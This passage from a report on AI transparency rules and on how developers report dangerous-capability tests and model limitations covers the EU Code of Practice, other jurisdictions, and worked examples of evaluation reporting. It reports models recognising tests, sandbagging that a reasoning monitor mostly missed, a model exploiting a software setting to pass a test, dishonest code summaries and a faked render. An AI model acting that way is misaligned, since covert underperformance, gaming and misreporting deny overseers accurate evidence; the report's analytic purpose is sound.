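This matters less for a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, since the developer will usually have to publish a transparency report in California anyway. Between 10^25 and 10^26, the state laws require nothing, and the Code's conditional promise is the only one of these rules that could lead to a public account of the model's risks.

Companies publish documents that look like the summaries the Code describes. Anthropic (2026) has a page headed "Model Report", dated 2 October 2026, with accounts of its models' capabilities, safety evaluations and safeguards, condensed from longer technical assessments. The shared name doesn't prove that Anthropic publishes them because of the Code. A company can use one document to satisfy several laws, or publish it voluntarily, so outsiders will often struggle to tell whether it thinks the Code requires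 a summary.

### Who signed, and what signing changes

Kroet (2025) reported that about 26 companies were among the first to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories in September 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. It called other parts of the Act and the Code "profoundly detrimental to innovation" in a statement quoted in The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Bertuzzi's *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (2025) reported that Meta declined to sign. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, which make some of the strongest open-weight models, are also not on the Commission's list.

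The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, states that these codes "do not grant a presumption of conformity". This now contradicts Martino Lena's description of signing as creating a "presumption of compliance" with Articles 53 and 55. The Safety and Security chapter likewise says that adherence is not conclusive evidence.

Signing the Code changes how a company demonstrates compliance. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, officials focus on whether a signatory is following the Code. A company that hasn't signed must explain how its own measures meet the Act, for instance by comparing them with the Code's, and can expect more requests for information and for access to its models. Bertuzzi wrote that signatories were also expected to face smaller fines. Although Meta hasn't signed, it must still evaluate any model with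 systemic risk, reduce those risks and tell the AI Office what it has done. But it has not promised to supply five random samples from each evaluation, or to publish a summary. Signatories can withdraw at any time.

The 2026 amendments left the substance of these duties unchanged and mainly gave companies more time to prepare for the rules on high-risk AI systems. Steptoe, a law firm, notes that the amendments did not suspend or defer the obligations on general-purpose models. They removed the Commission's power to approve a code by a formal legal act, and the Commission must instead publish its assessment of whether a code is adequate. Companies still have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models released before 2 August 2025.

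Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to enforce the rules, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August and asked providers of models with systemic risk extra questions about Article 55, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

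### South Korea, China and the G7

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Developers of systems above a computing threshold must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life and have a process for handling safety incidents. A government decree sets the threshold at 10^26 operations and adds other conditions. Developers submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. Services that use generative AI must tell users so and label what it produces, but the Act doesn't entitle users to see the risk assessment.

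China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 2023, require providers to carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China if their public service could shape opinion or mobilise people. This applies regardless of how much computing power went into the service. Providers must also tell the public which users and uses the service is meant for. The authorities publish lists of the services that have completed the process, with the provider's name and a filing number, but not the assessments.

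Chinese technical guidance from 2024 sets pass marks, which neither the Code nor the American laws do. A model should refuse at least 95% of the test questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of those it ought to answer. Such numbers make filings easy to compare. But much of the testing concerns politically forbidden content, and a high refusal rate on prepared questions doesn't show how the model would respond to a determined user.

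Under the G7 scheme, companies have been able since February 2025 to answer a questionnaire about how they follow the Hiroshima code of conduct. The OECD publishes the answers, and no regulator receives a fuller version. The questions mostly concern general practices, so a company can explain how it looks for misuse, as OpenAI did, without giving results for any particular model. Taking part is voluntary, so a company can also leave out whatever it doesn't want to discuss.

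### Should officials see the evidence first?

A confidential report can cover things that few companies would willingly publish. In a Model Report, Corbel must outline its plans for developing the model over the next six months, how it protects the weights from theft, and what conditions would make its own safety argument fail. Samwald and colleagues note that the Act's confidentiality rules cover what companies send to the AI Office. Corbel's lawyers would probably cut some of those conditions if the company had to publish them.

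But the AI Office also enforces the Act, and companies may be guarded with an organisation that can get them fined. The drafters seem to have anticipated this for incidents, since the chapter states that reporting one "is not an admission of wrongdoing". Its opening principles give no such assurance about Model Reports. Confidentiality removes the fear of bad publicity, probably the larger concern for a well-known company, but not the fear of penalties.

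Security is a better reason for keeping some material private, because a jailbreak description that helps officials can also help attackers. Even a number on its own can help attackers, for example by showing that the pathogen filter works in English but works badly in Portuguese. Security justifies removing particular details, which the Code already allows, but it doesn't justify withholding a whole report.

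The main drawback of reporting to officials first is that nobody outside can check the report. If Corbel misinterprets a test, it is up to the AI Office's staff to notice. Outsiders may learn that officials are asking questions, but the confidentiality rules protect the answers. For example, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. By contrast, Martino Lena could criticize OpenAI's scoring rule only because OpenAI had put it in a public system card.

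The Code also involves outsiders in other ways. Independent evaluators must normally test a model before release, and they keep control over publishing their findings, subject to confidentiality. After release, companies must give enough outside evaluators free access, and they may not retaliate against researchers who test in good faith and disclose responsibly. The AI Office has also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and businesses that build on the models. These measures are real checks on the model, but they don't let anyone compare what Corbel told the AI Office with what an outside researcher found, unless an insider leaks the report.

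Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office maintain a public taxonomy of the points at which companies make judgments that science alone can't settle. Each company would state its choice at each point and the principles behind it. Outsiders could then see, for example, that one company counts refusals as successes while another counts them as failures, and ask why, without seeing any dangerous outputs. They would still have to trust the companies' test results.

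For models that both the EU and California cover, the AI Office already has the full results behind the public summary. It is therefore well placed to notice when a summary is accurate sentence by sentence but misleading as a whole, though the Code does not require it to tell the public.

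## Reporting capabilities: from a test result to a public statement

Whether a published summary misleads people depends on how the company turned its test results into that summary. One claim about GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, is documented in enough detail to trace from test result to public statement. OpenAI uses two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical, and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains why the company treats the model as High in biology and chemistry. Part of the evidence came from a virology test.

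### A virology score, step by step

The claim begins with a harm scenario. OpenAI's concern here is that novices might get meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. It assumes that one of their main obstacles is practical laboratory skill, especially working out why an experiment has failed. If a report omits the scenario, readers can't judge whether the test is relevant to the danger. A model that recites textbook facts about viruses may add little to what a novice could look up.

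The test came from SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit. Each of its 322 questions describes a laboratory problem and lists between four and ten statements. The model gets credit only if it picks every true statement and no false one. Astra scored 55.78% in this format. In 2025 OpenAI reported 59% for its o3 model, but on an early version of the test and in an easier format with a single right answer. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) reports that o3 scored 44% when SecureBio ran it in the harder format. A reader who compared only the 59% and the 55.78% would wrongly conclude that OpenAI's models had got slightly worse at virology.

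A report also has to say which version of the model took the test. Developers often have a version that refuses dangerous requests and a "helpful-only" version that doesn't. Astra refused 7.33% of the virology questions, and OpenAI counted those refusals as successes, the choice that Martino Lena discussed. This raised the score from 55.78% to 63.11%. SecureBio, which tested a pre-release version, left refused questions out of the calculation and got 57.8%. SecureBio's method would give about 60% on OpenAI's figures (55.78 ÷ (100 − 7.33)).

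All of these scores are well above OpenAI's threshold of 31%, so the choice makes no difference here. It matters on another OpenAI test, which has 60 multiple-choice questions about hands-on laboratory knowledge. The published percentages work out to 38 right answers, 6 wrong ones and 16 that Astra refused or didn't fully answer. The threshold is 80%, and Astra scores 63% if those 16 count as failures or 90% if they count as successes. A report that gave only the 63% figure would wrongly place Astra below the threshold.

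OpenAI writes that it tried a variety of elicitation methods and that its results are a lower bound on what the model can do, but readers can't tell how far above that bound the model's true ability might be. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for such reports, gives an invented example of a more useful disclosure. In the example, six researchers work on elicitation for eight weeks, and the model can search scientific databases and write answers twice as long as the public product allows. The paper also cites evidence that a single technique, such as training a model to use tools, can raise the model's scores enough to rival those of a significantly larger one.

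Without a comparison, a reader might take Astra's score of 56% for a poor result. The 36 virology experts whom SecureBio recruited averaged 22.1%, so Astra's score was about two and a half times theirs. Comparing a model with existing resources is also useful, because the danger depends partly on what people can already do with them. In a different test, OpenAI compared Astra's DNA designs with those of Ledidi, a freely available program, and Astra's were better only 11.27% of the time. On that task, Astra would add little to what people can already do with the free program. However, OpenAI is retiring the test because the scores are determined by another model's predictions, which nobody has checked in a laboratory.

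Companies should also say how uncertain the score is. With 322 questions, chance alone could move Astra's virology score by about 5 percentage points either way, which leaves it far above the threshold. The result is less clear on a 108-question test about failed laboratory procedures, where Astra scored 45.37% after the adjustment for refusals, below a threshold of 54%. A rough 95% range for the true score, counting each question once, runs from 36% to 55%, so the threshold is just inside the range. Repeated runs would narrow the range a little, but the threshold is itself uncertain because it comes from only 19 scientists. Researchers often skip this step. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a review of 445 papers on benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions or tasks) in which only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

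The 31% threshold for the virology test is roughly the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. McCaslin and colleagues want companies to say whether they set such thresholds before running the test. Otherwise, a company that has seen a score of 56% could set the threshold at 60%. Readers also need to know the threshold. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 78.05% on a test of debugging research code, below its threshold for High, but the text doesn't give that threshold, so readers can't tell how close the model came to it.

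The last step is the published conclusion. Astra exceeded the thresholds on three of the four tests of this kind, and OpenAI concludes that it should treat the model as High as a precaution. It adds that two of those three tests may have become too easy to be informative, and that uplift studies, which compare how well people do laboratory work with and without the model, might change the conclusion. Without those qualifications, "High" would look like a measurement, although it is partly a cautious judgment.

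### What fifty failures show

Low scores are harder to report well. Suppose Corbel, the imaginary developer from earlier sections, gives its model 50 attempts at a task in planning laboratory work, and it fails every time. Corbel writes in its transparency report, "We found no evidence that the model has this capability." That statement is true, but it would also be true if the model had made five attempts or none.

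Let *p* be the model's true chance of success on each attempt. If the attempts are independent, the chance of 50 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)^50. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^50 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 0.058

A model that succeeds 5.8% of the time would still fail all 50 attempts in about one of every twenty such tests. If Corbel had stopped after five failures, the upper bound on the success rate would be 45% instead of 5.8%. To get it below 1%, Corbel would need 299 failures in a row.

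People who want to misuse a model can try more than once. With a success rate of 5.8%, 20 attempts would give them about a 70% chance of at least one success. How dangerous this is depends on whether they could recognise the good answer among the bad ones, and on how much each failure would set them back.

The bound only accounts for chance. If Corbel made ten attempts at each of five tasks, it would learn fairly little about a sixth. If the testers gave the model no web access, or stopped after one style of prompt, its success rate with better elicitation could be much higher than 5.8%. Corbel's sentence hides all of this. A more useful version would be:

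> A version of the model that does not refuse requests failed all 50 attempts at this task. The model had web search and could run code, and two testers spent 60 hours improving its prompts. Under these conditions, its true success rate could be as high as 5.8% (95% upper bound). Graduate biologists succeeded in 6 of 20 attempts. Before testing, we decided to rule the capability out only if the upper bound was below 2%, so we have not ruled it out.

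This takes more space, but it lets readers disagree with Corbel. They might think that 60 hours was too little, or that graduate biologists were the wrong comparison. It also shows what would change the conclusion, since another 99 failures would bring the bound below 2%.

A score of zero can be a reason to check the test itself. On a protein-binding task, Astra scored 0.0%, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.6%. It would be odd for a model that is stronger in most areas to lose an ability completely. OpenAI is retiring the test, partly because some earlier versions of Astra had inferred the number of right answers to each question from the name of a software setting. That flaw would tend to raise scores, so it doesn't explain the zero.

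### STREAM, a standard for reporting tests

McCaslin and colleagues published the first version of STREAM in August 2025, after comments from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. It covers benchmarks in chemistry and biology. Its 28 criteria fall into six groups: the threat, how the test was built and graded, elicitation, performance, comparisons, and interpretation. Some criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automated graders, so at most 23 apply to any one test.

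A report can earn half a point or a full point on each criterion. For uncertainty, it earns half a point for giving a confidence interval and a full point if it also states clearly how many times the company ran the test. McCaslin and colleagues tried to make the criteria hard to satisfy with formulaic answers. They avoided broad questions, such as whether a report describes how the developers made the test, because one vague sentence would satisfy them. Instead, a company has to say what experience the question-writers had and whether anyone checked the answer key independently.

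The largest group, with nine criteria, covers how tests are built and graded. For instance, readers should learn whether human graders knew which answers came from a model and how often the graders disagreed. The group on interpretation covers more of the company's own decision-making, including which results would have changed the conclusion, how long staff had to interpret the tests before release, and whether anyone notably disagreed.

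Companies don't lose points for leaving out sensitive details if they share them with an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publish that body's statement about those details. This seems a sensible way to handle secrecy, though readers have to trust the body's judgment.

STREAM grades only the reporting, so a thorough description of a bad test could get full marks. This is less of a weakness than it sounds, because outside experts can criticise a bad test once they know how it worked. STREAM also gives credit only for information in the report itself, so a company gets none for experts' scores that a benchmark's creators published elsewhere.

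Reed and colleagues applied the criteria to three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. On its best-reported test, the o3 report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria. The best result for Opus 4 was 11 of 23, and for Gemini 5 of 19. Eight of the criteria were each fully met by at least one company on some test, so companies could improve considerably by copying each other. But seven criteria were not met by any report, even in part. No report included a sample question, full details of elicitation, or a description of the specific results that would have changed the company's conclusions.

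The omissions made the results harder to interpret. Google compared Gemini's scores only with those of earlier Gemini models, so readers could tell that the new model had improved but not whether its scores were high. When Reed and colleagues added experts' scores from other publications, Gemini outperformed the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the rest. Anthropic described a private set of 33 questions on biological weapons but gave no example, so readers couldn't tell whether the model had to recall facts or plan a procedure.

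These results are a weak guide to how companies report now. All three reports came out before STREAM, and Reed and colleagues chose companies that were already relatively open. The three assessors had also helped write the standard, although they let the companies challenge their scores. OpenAI has since changed at least one practice the assessors criticised. For Astra, it used SecureBio's preferred format for the virology test and said so.

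### "Cannot rule out" and "has reached"

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra, a still unreleased model, had reached the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. A model meets that threshold if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws, at all levels of severity, in many well-defended critical systems without human help. It also meets the threshold if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a broad goal. At the time of the announcement, OpenAI had a few days of internal test results and some expert assessments.

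By 1 September the claim had changed. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) stated that the model "meets" the threshold, and the company repeated this when it released Astra two days later.

The August claim meant only that the results so far were compatible with a Critical capability, which can also be true of a model that lacks the capability. The less a company tests, the easier this claim is to make. Corbel could make it about a model that had failed 50 times out of 50. The September claim was about the model itself, so it needed evidence that Astra could do what the definition describes. When a capability has a numerical threshold, a company can't rule out the capability if the top of the plausible range is above the threshold, but it should say the model has reached the threshold only if the bottom of the range is above it too.

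The added evidence came from several tests of different quality. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public benchmark in which models write attacks for known flaws. This was weak evidence because OpenAI suspected that Astra had learned about some of the flaws in training. In one case, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given and instead used a different known flaw from memory. OpenAI therefore made a new test set from 20 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra did much better than its predecessor on this set, and during the test it also found and exploited two previously unreported flaws.

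OpenAI's experts then had Astra attack a widely used browser and the core of an operating system. They supervised for safety but weren't allowed to give it ideas. Astra broke into the browser after 29 hours, but the experts later found that the copy it attacked lacked some of the public version's protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to break into the public version. The attack on the operating system took less than 12 hours. The system card describes the problem with the first browser test, while the 1 September announcement mentions only the success.

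This supports "has reached" much more strongly than a benchmark score would, but it doesn't fully match the definition. OpenAI says Astra can exploit flaws across "many well-protected systems", while the public account of the expert tests describes two. Irregular, an outside security firm, reported that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But none of Astra's successes were against a target with all its defences in place, and both models failed all seven of the hardest challenges. OpenAI is withholding product names and technical details because the flaws may still be open, so outsiders can't tell whether "many" is justified. If OpenAI has overstated the capability, the main result is probably some unnecessary safeguards and delay.

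A company can act on the weaker claim before it has evidence for the stronger one. In August, OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet its new security requirements and began monitoring all uses of the model as an agent. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 explained that the company released the model with stricter safeguards because it couldn't rule out that the model would give dangerous help with weapons. Acting early is sensible, but the company still needs to state in its report which claim it is making. Otherwise, readers may take a precaution as proof of danger, or assume the company is only being cautious when it has demonstrated a danger.

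### Models that recognise a test

If a company reports that a model can't do something, it is assuming that the model tried. This is less certain if the model detects that it is being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) collected 746 records of conversations and coding sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked 12 models which were which. A model's score was the chance that it would rate a random test as more test-like than a random real session, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than the same company's older models in the study.

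Li and colleagues asked the models directly whether they were being evaluated, so their results don't show how often a model reasons about this unprompted. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, measured this in Astra during tests of deception and sabotage. At the highest reasoning setting, Astra's written reasoning mentioned that it was being evaluated in 50.6% of samples. One setting lower, the figure was 41.1%, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5. Because of this and its short testing period, Apollo concluded that the low rates of bad behaviour it found were not substantial evidence about the model either way.

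Test recognition has a different effect on capability tests. If a model breaks into a browser, it has that ability whether or not it thinks the browser is part of a test. A success doesn't show the ability being tested if the model found a shortcut, as the earlier versions of Astra did with the protein test. A failure is harder to interpret because the model might have underperformed on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*. Test recognition therefore mostly weakens claims that a model lacks a capability.

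OpenAI tested whether it would notice if Astra deliberately did badly on an evaluation. When told to do badly on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, Astra's accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told Astra to avoid detection, a monitor that read the model's reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the questions Astra had deliberately missed, compared with nearly 100% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was following instructions, so this doesn't show that it held back in the real evaluations. But OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch the model if it did so covertly.

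There is some evidence that recognition matters less than these figures suggest. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a 2026 finding by Knecht and colleagues that reasoning models' statements that they are in a test have little effect on what they do. The finding leaves open what happens when models recognise a test without mentioning it, and Li and colleagues note that explicit mentions give only a lower bound on how often recognition happens.

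Companies can report how they looked for sandbagging. According to a passage reproduced in *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2 Frontier Alignment*, Anthropic had a model look for sandbagging or refusals in a random sample of 1,000 transcripts from Claude Opus 4.6's dangerous-capability tests, including some from a helpful-only version. One objection in the paper's commentary is that this check relies on a model at least sometimes revealing its intention to sandbag in its visible reasoning, which could stop being true just when sandbagging becomes dangerous. OpenAI's results with Astra make that objection more serious.

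### Tests that have become too easy

A test is *saturated* when the strongest models do so well on it that their scores no longer distinguish them. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) counts a single question as saturated once the three strongest reference models all answer it correctly on their first attempt. Whole benchmarks can saturate well below 100%, for instance because some of the official answers are wrong. *EvalSafetyGap* cites a study of 60 widely used benchmarks that found high or very high saturation in 29 of them.

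Easy tests used to be useful for ruling out dangerous capabilities. A model that couldn't answer simple laboratory questions almost certainly couldn't guide someone through a difficult procedure. Once a model passes such a test, the company can say only that the test no longer rules the capability out. Passing doesn't prove that the model has the capability, because the dangerous task may be much harder than the test.

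New tests don't always stay useful for long. OpenAI retired two cybersecurity tests before Astra's release because models had saturated them, and added SRE-Bench, in which models must work out how programs function without seeing the source code. Astra solved 99.2% of the challenges when given four attempts at each, so SRE-Bench was already close to saturated the first time it appeared in an OpenAI system card.

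When tests become too easy for a model, companies rely more on people's judgment. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examined Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company. Models had saturated most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. They know the work well, and their answers may be better evidence than another benchmark. But the sample is small, and they work for the company that wants to release the model. Even if all 16 had given the same answer, up to about 17% of similar staff could disagree, by the formula used for the 50 failures.

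According to MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, Anthropic's later conclusion that Claude Mythos 5.1 couldn't replace the specialised experts needed to develop a new biological or chemical weapon also depended on evaluations that need a lot of human work. Such evaluations can reflect the real danger more closely than multiple-choice questions, but they are slower to repeat for each new model, and the report has to describe the people involved as carefully as the model.

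Another option is to get more information from the old questions. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* proposes comparing pairs of answers, since one correct solution can still be better than another. This predicted models' abilities better than the baseline method, but the advantage shrank under a stricter definition of saturation.

Replacing a test also means replacing its threshold. OpenAI says it was difficult to set thresholds for its three new tests of the Critical level in biology, and it settled on preliminary figures after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. Astra scored below all three thresholds. On the test of predicting how well bat coronaviruses enter cells, it scored 0.45 against a threshold of 0.75. Thirty-six experts answered the virology questions, but no group of experts has taken this prediction test, so readers can't check whether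 0.75 is the right threshold.

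## Reporting limitations: where a model fails and what its tests cannot show

Companies use the word "limitation" both for failures of the model and for gaps in the evidence about it. Inventing legal citations, for example, is a failure users need to know about. But if the company never tested the model in Korean, the limitation is a gap in the evidence, and the model may handle Korean very well.

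A model's failures are easy to confuse with the limits of its tests. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes giving AI models real tasks from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. For one task, GPT-6 Astra had to run a pilot experiment on other models. It allowed them too little text to work with, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then treated the missing answers as a key finding about what those models could do. A developer could make the same mistake in a system card, and a reader who saw only the failure rate couldn't correct it.

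### Model cards

The usual starting point for this kind of reporting is *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell et al., 2019), which proposed that developers publish a short, standardized document with each model so that people could compare models before choosing one. According to *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022), the proposed card has nine sections. "Intended Use" lists the main users and uses, along with out-of-scope uses that people could easily confuse with the intended ones. The section on ethical considerations covers the risks the developers foresaw and what they did about them. "Caveats and Recommendations" covers concerns that don't fit elsewhere.

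One of the two sample cards was for a model that detects smiles in photographs. The card ruled out using the model to detect emotions, because the people who labelled the photographs had recorded how faces looked, not how anyone felt. It also disclosed that the test data had no labels for race or skin type, so the developers couldn't check whether the model made more mistakes on some groups than on others.

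Developers often left the limitations section of model cards blank. *What's documented in AI?* (2024), an analysis of about 32,000 model cards, found that developers filled in the sections on limitations, evaluation and environmental impact least often.

No company can list every way a frontier model fails, because people use it for thousands of jobs. A smile detector does only one job, so its developers can guess most of the ways people will misuse it. Frontier models' remaining failures are also becoming harder to describe. Mollick (2026) writes in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that Claude Fable 5.2 still falls well behind people in parts of many tasks, but that the gaps are no longer mainly simple errors or invented facts.

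### Rewriting a stock warning

Suppose Corbel, the imaginary developer, warns that its model "may produce inaccurate information". The same is true of every other model, and of most encyclopedias. A hospital supplier that wants to use the model to copy dosage tables needs to know how often it fails at that task, under what conditions, what harm could follow, and what to do instead. With invented numbers, Corbel could write:

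A company's report might include a disclosure like this hypothetical one: "We asked the model to copy doses from one-page English tables into a spreadsheet. It entered at least one wrong dose for 31 of 500 photographed tables (6.2%) and 4 of 500 typed tables (0.8%). In 24 of the 31 photographed cases, it gave no sign of doubt. Because a wrong dose could injure a patient, we recommend using typed tables where possible and having a pharmacist check every figure against the original. We have not tested handwritten tables or other languages."

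A clinic that copies 40 photographed tables a day can now work out that two or three of them will probably contain an error, compared with about two a week if the tables were typed. Without the last sentence, which is about the evidence, a clinic in Lisbon might assume that the 0.8% error rate applied to tables in Portuguese.

The 24 errors without any sign of doubt need to be reported separately, because staff who check only the entries the model flagged will miss them. The same problem affects longer work. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), subtitled "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise", describes a test in which models tried to discover a machine-learning technique as good as one in a recent paper they had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15% of the improvement in that paper.

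Averages can hide failures in less common languages. If Corbel's model misreads 2% of English tables and 12% of Bengali ones, and 95% of the test tables are in English and the rest in Bengali, the overall failure rate is 2.5%. A hospital in Dhaka using Bengali tables would see almost five times that rate. The transparency report's list of supported languages wouldn't reveal the gap, since the model does support Bengali.

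Long tasks give a model more chances to go wrong. If Corbel's model gets each step right 98% of the time and can't recover from a mistake, it will finish a 20-step job correctly only about 67% of the time (0.98^20). Success also depends on the kind of work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software engineering*, reported OpenAI's figures for AI agents doing research work. The agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running a trained model). A single figure for "AI research" would tell a manager little about which jobs to hand over.

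The way a model has to work can matter even more. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) cites METR's finding that when models had to operate a computer by looking at the screen, the tasks they could complete were 40 to 100 times shorter than in METR's headline results.

Precise numbers can mislead too. A hospital's tables may be more crowded than Corbel's, so the hospital should treat the 6.2% as a reason to test a sample of them, not as a forecast. Corbel also can't run 1,000 trials for every possible use. It could reasonably start with the uses it advertises and those where a mistake would be serious, especially since EU law already requires it to give businesses that build on the model a good understanding of its limitations.

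### Measured failure rates

Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 gives a failure rate that the company measured by monitoring the model in use. Fewer than 0.01% of monitored *completions*, or individual responses, included unwanted actions that the model took to complete a user's task.

That rate is easy to misread because an agent may produce hundreds of completions in a single job. If each completion carried an independent 0.01% risk, a job with 200 completions would have about a 2% chance of at least one such action (1 − 0.9999^200). The actions may instead cluster in a few difficult jobs, which would make the share of affected jobs smaller. The rate also includes only the actions that monitoring caught. A company that publishes a rate per completion should also publish one per job and estimate how many cases its monitoring misses.

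Other rates come from prepared tests. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026) cites a result from page 155 of Anthropic's June system card, in which Claude Fable 5 gave dishonest summaries of code in 4.6% of cases, compared with 65.2% for the older Sonnet 4.6. The 4.6% rate can't be compared with the 0.01%, because testers often choose situations in which a model is likely to fail. But the result is useful to a programmer who already works with Sonnet 4.6. The new model's summaries are much more reliable, but some were still dishonest in the test, so important code needs a direct check.

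Companies can also describe a limitation clearly without a number. According to Anthropic's September card, Mythos 5.1 is "less honest under pressure than recent Claude models". It more often complies when a business uses standing instructions to make it assert something it knows to be false. This description identifies the condition and gives a comparison, which is much better than a warning about inaccuracy. A company building a sales assistant would still want to know how often this happens and whether different instructions would prevent it.

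Sometimes it is unclear which model a score describes. Claude Fable 5 had safeguards that passed some requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that this happened on roughly 8% of the tasks when the testing firm Artificial Analysis evaluated Fable 5. Artificial Analysis included the older model's answers in the score. Another firm, Vals AI, published one set of scores that included those answers and another that counted every refusal as a failure. Publishing both was better, because the first shows customers what the service will deliver and the second shows how much of the work Fable 5 did itself.

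### The same benchmark score, but different work

Many reports rely on benchmark scores, which can be a poor guide to where a model will fail. On Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, a record at the time, and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied with it (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). But *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reports that when Epoch graded by hand how well the models did its own work, Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%.

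In *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe an earlier round that Epoch ran in October. Six models attempted 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model got its own workspace, a Google account and roughly the information a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task, with no human help. Its score was the share of requirements it met from a list that Epoch would also apply to its staff. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with 65% each.

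A score of 65% doesn't mean 65% of the work was ready to use. In October, Hong and colleagues wrote that Epoch would have rejected the work on every task or sent it back for revision if a person had submitted it. In November, none of the six models met the employee standard on any task, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings.

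Epoch AI's February article argues that benchmarks favour tidy tasks with a clear end because they have to run quickly and be scored automatically. Combining benchmarks also hides differences between subjects, which were large enough to reverse the order among September's leading models. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall against 164 for Fable 5.1, but that Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164 on software engineering alone.

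The 17-point gap is less reliable than it looks. With 11 equally weighted tasks, as in October, failing two completely would lower a model's average by 18 points. The work also comes from a single organisation with its own standards. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) tested models on 206 professional tasks in fields such as chip design, law and finance, and found the reverse order. They ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first, though they judged it bad at software engineering. Epoch's result is therefore weak evidence that Fable 5.2 is better at professional work in general, but much stronger evidence that two models with the same index score can differ widely on a particular employer's work.

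If Corbel's model ties with a rival on an index, Corbel shouldn't tell a law firm that the two are equally good at drafting contracts. It should have lawyers grade a sample of contracts and report how many they would accept without changes. It should also report results by task, because an average over contracts, letters and case summaries could hide a failure on one of them, just as the index does.

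Companies have good reason not to rely on models for grading, though they will be tempted to because human grading is slow and expensive. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that GPT-5.5 produced a fake render for a 3D design job, which a grader could catch only by opening the project and inspecting the geometry. An AI judge that can't reliably operate the software won't do this. Hong also found that the models preferred their own output to better work by people. Automated grading could therefore miss the failures that a limitations section is meant to report.

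### When to revise a report

Reports can go out of date within days. Anthropic published the system card for Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and corrected it on 11 June. One correction changed the effort setting at which the model did best on a test called Vending-Bench from "max" to "high", which could matter to a customer paying for "max".

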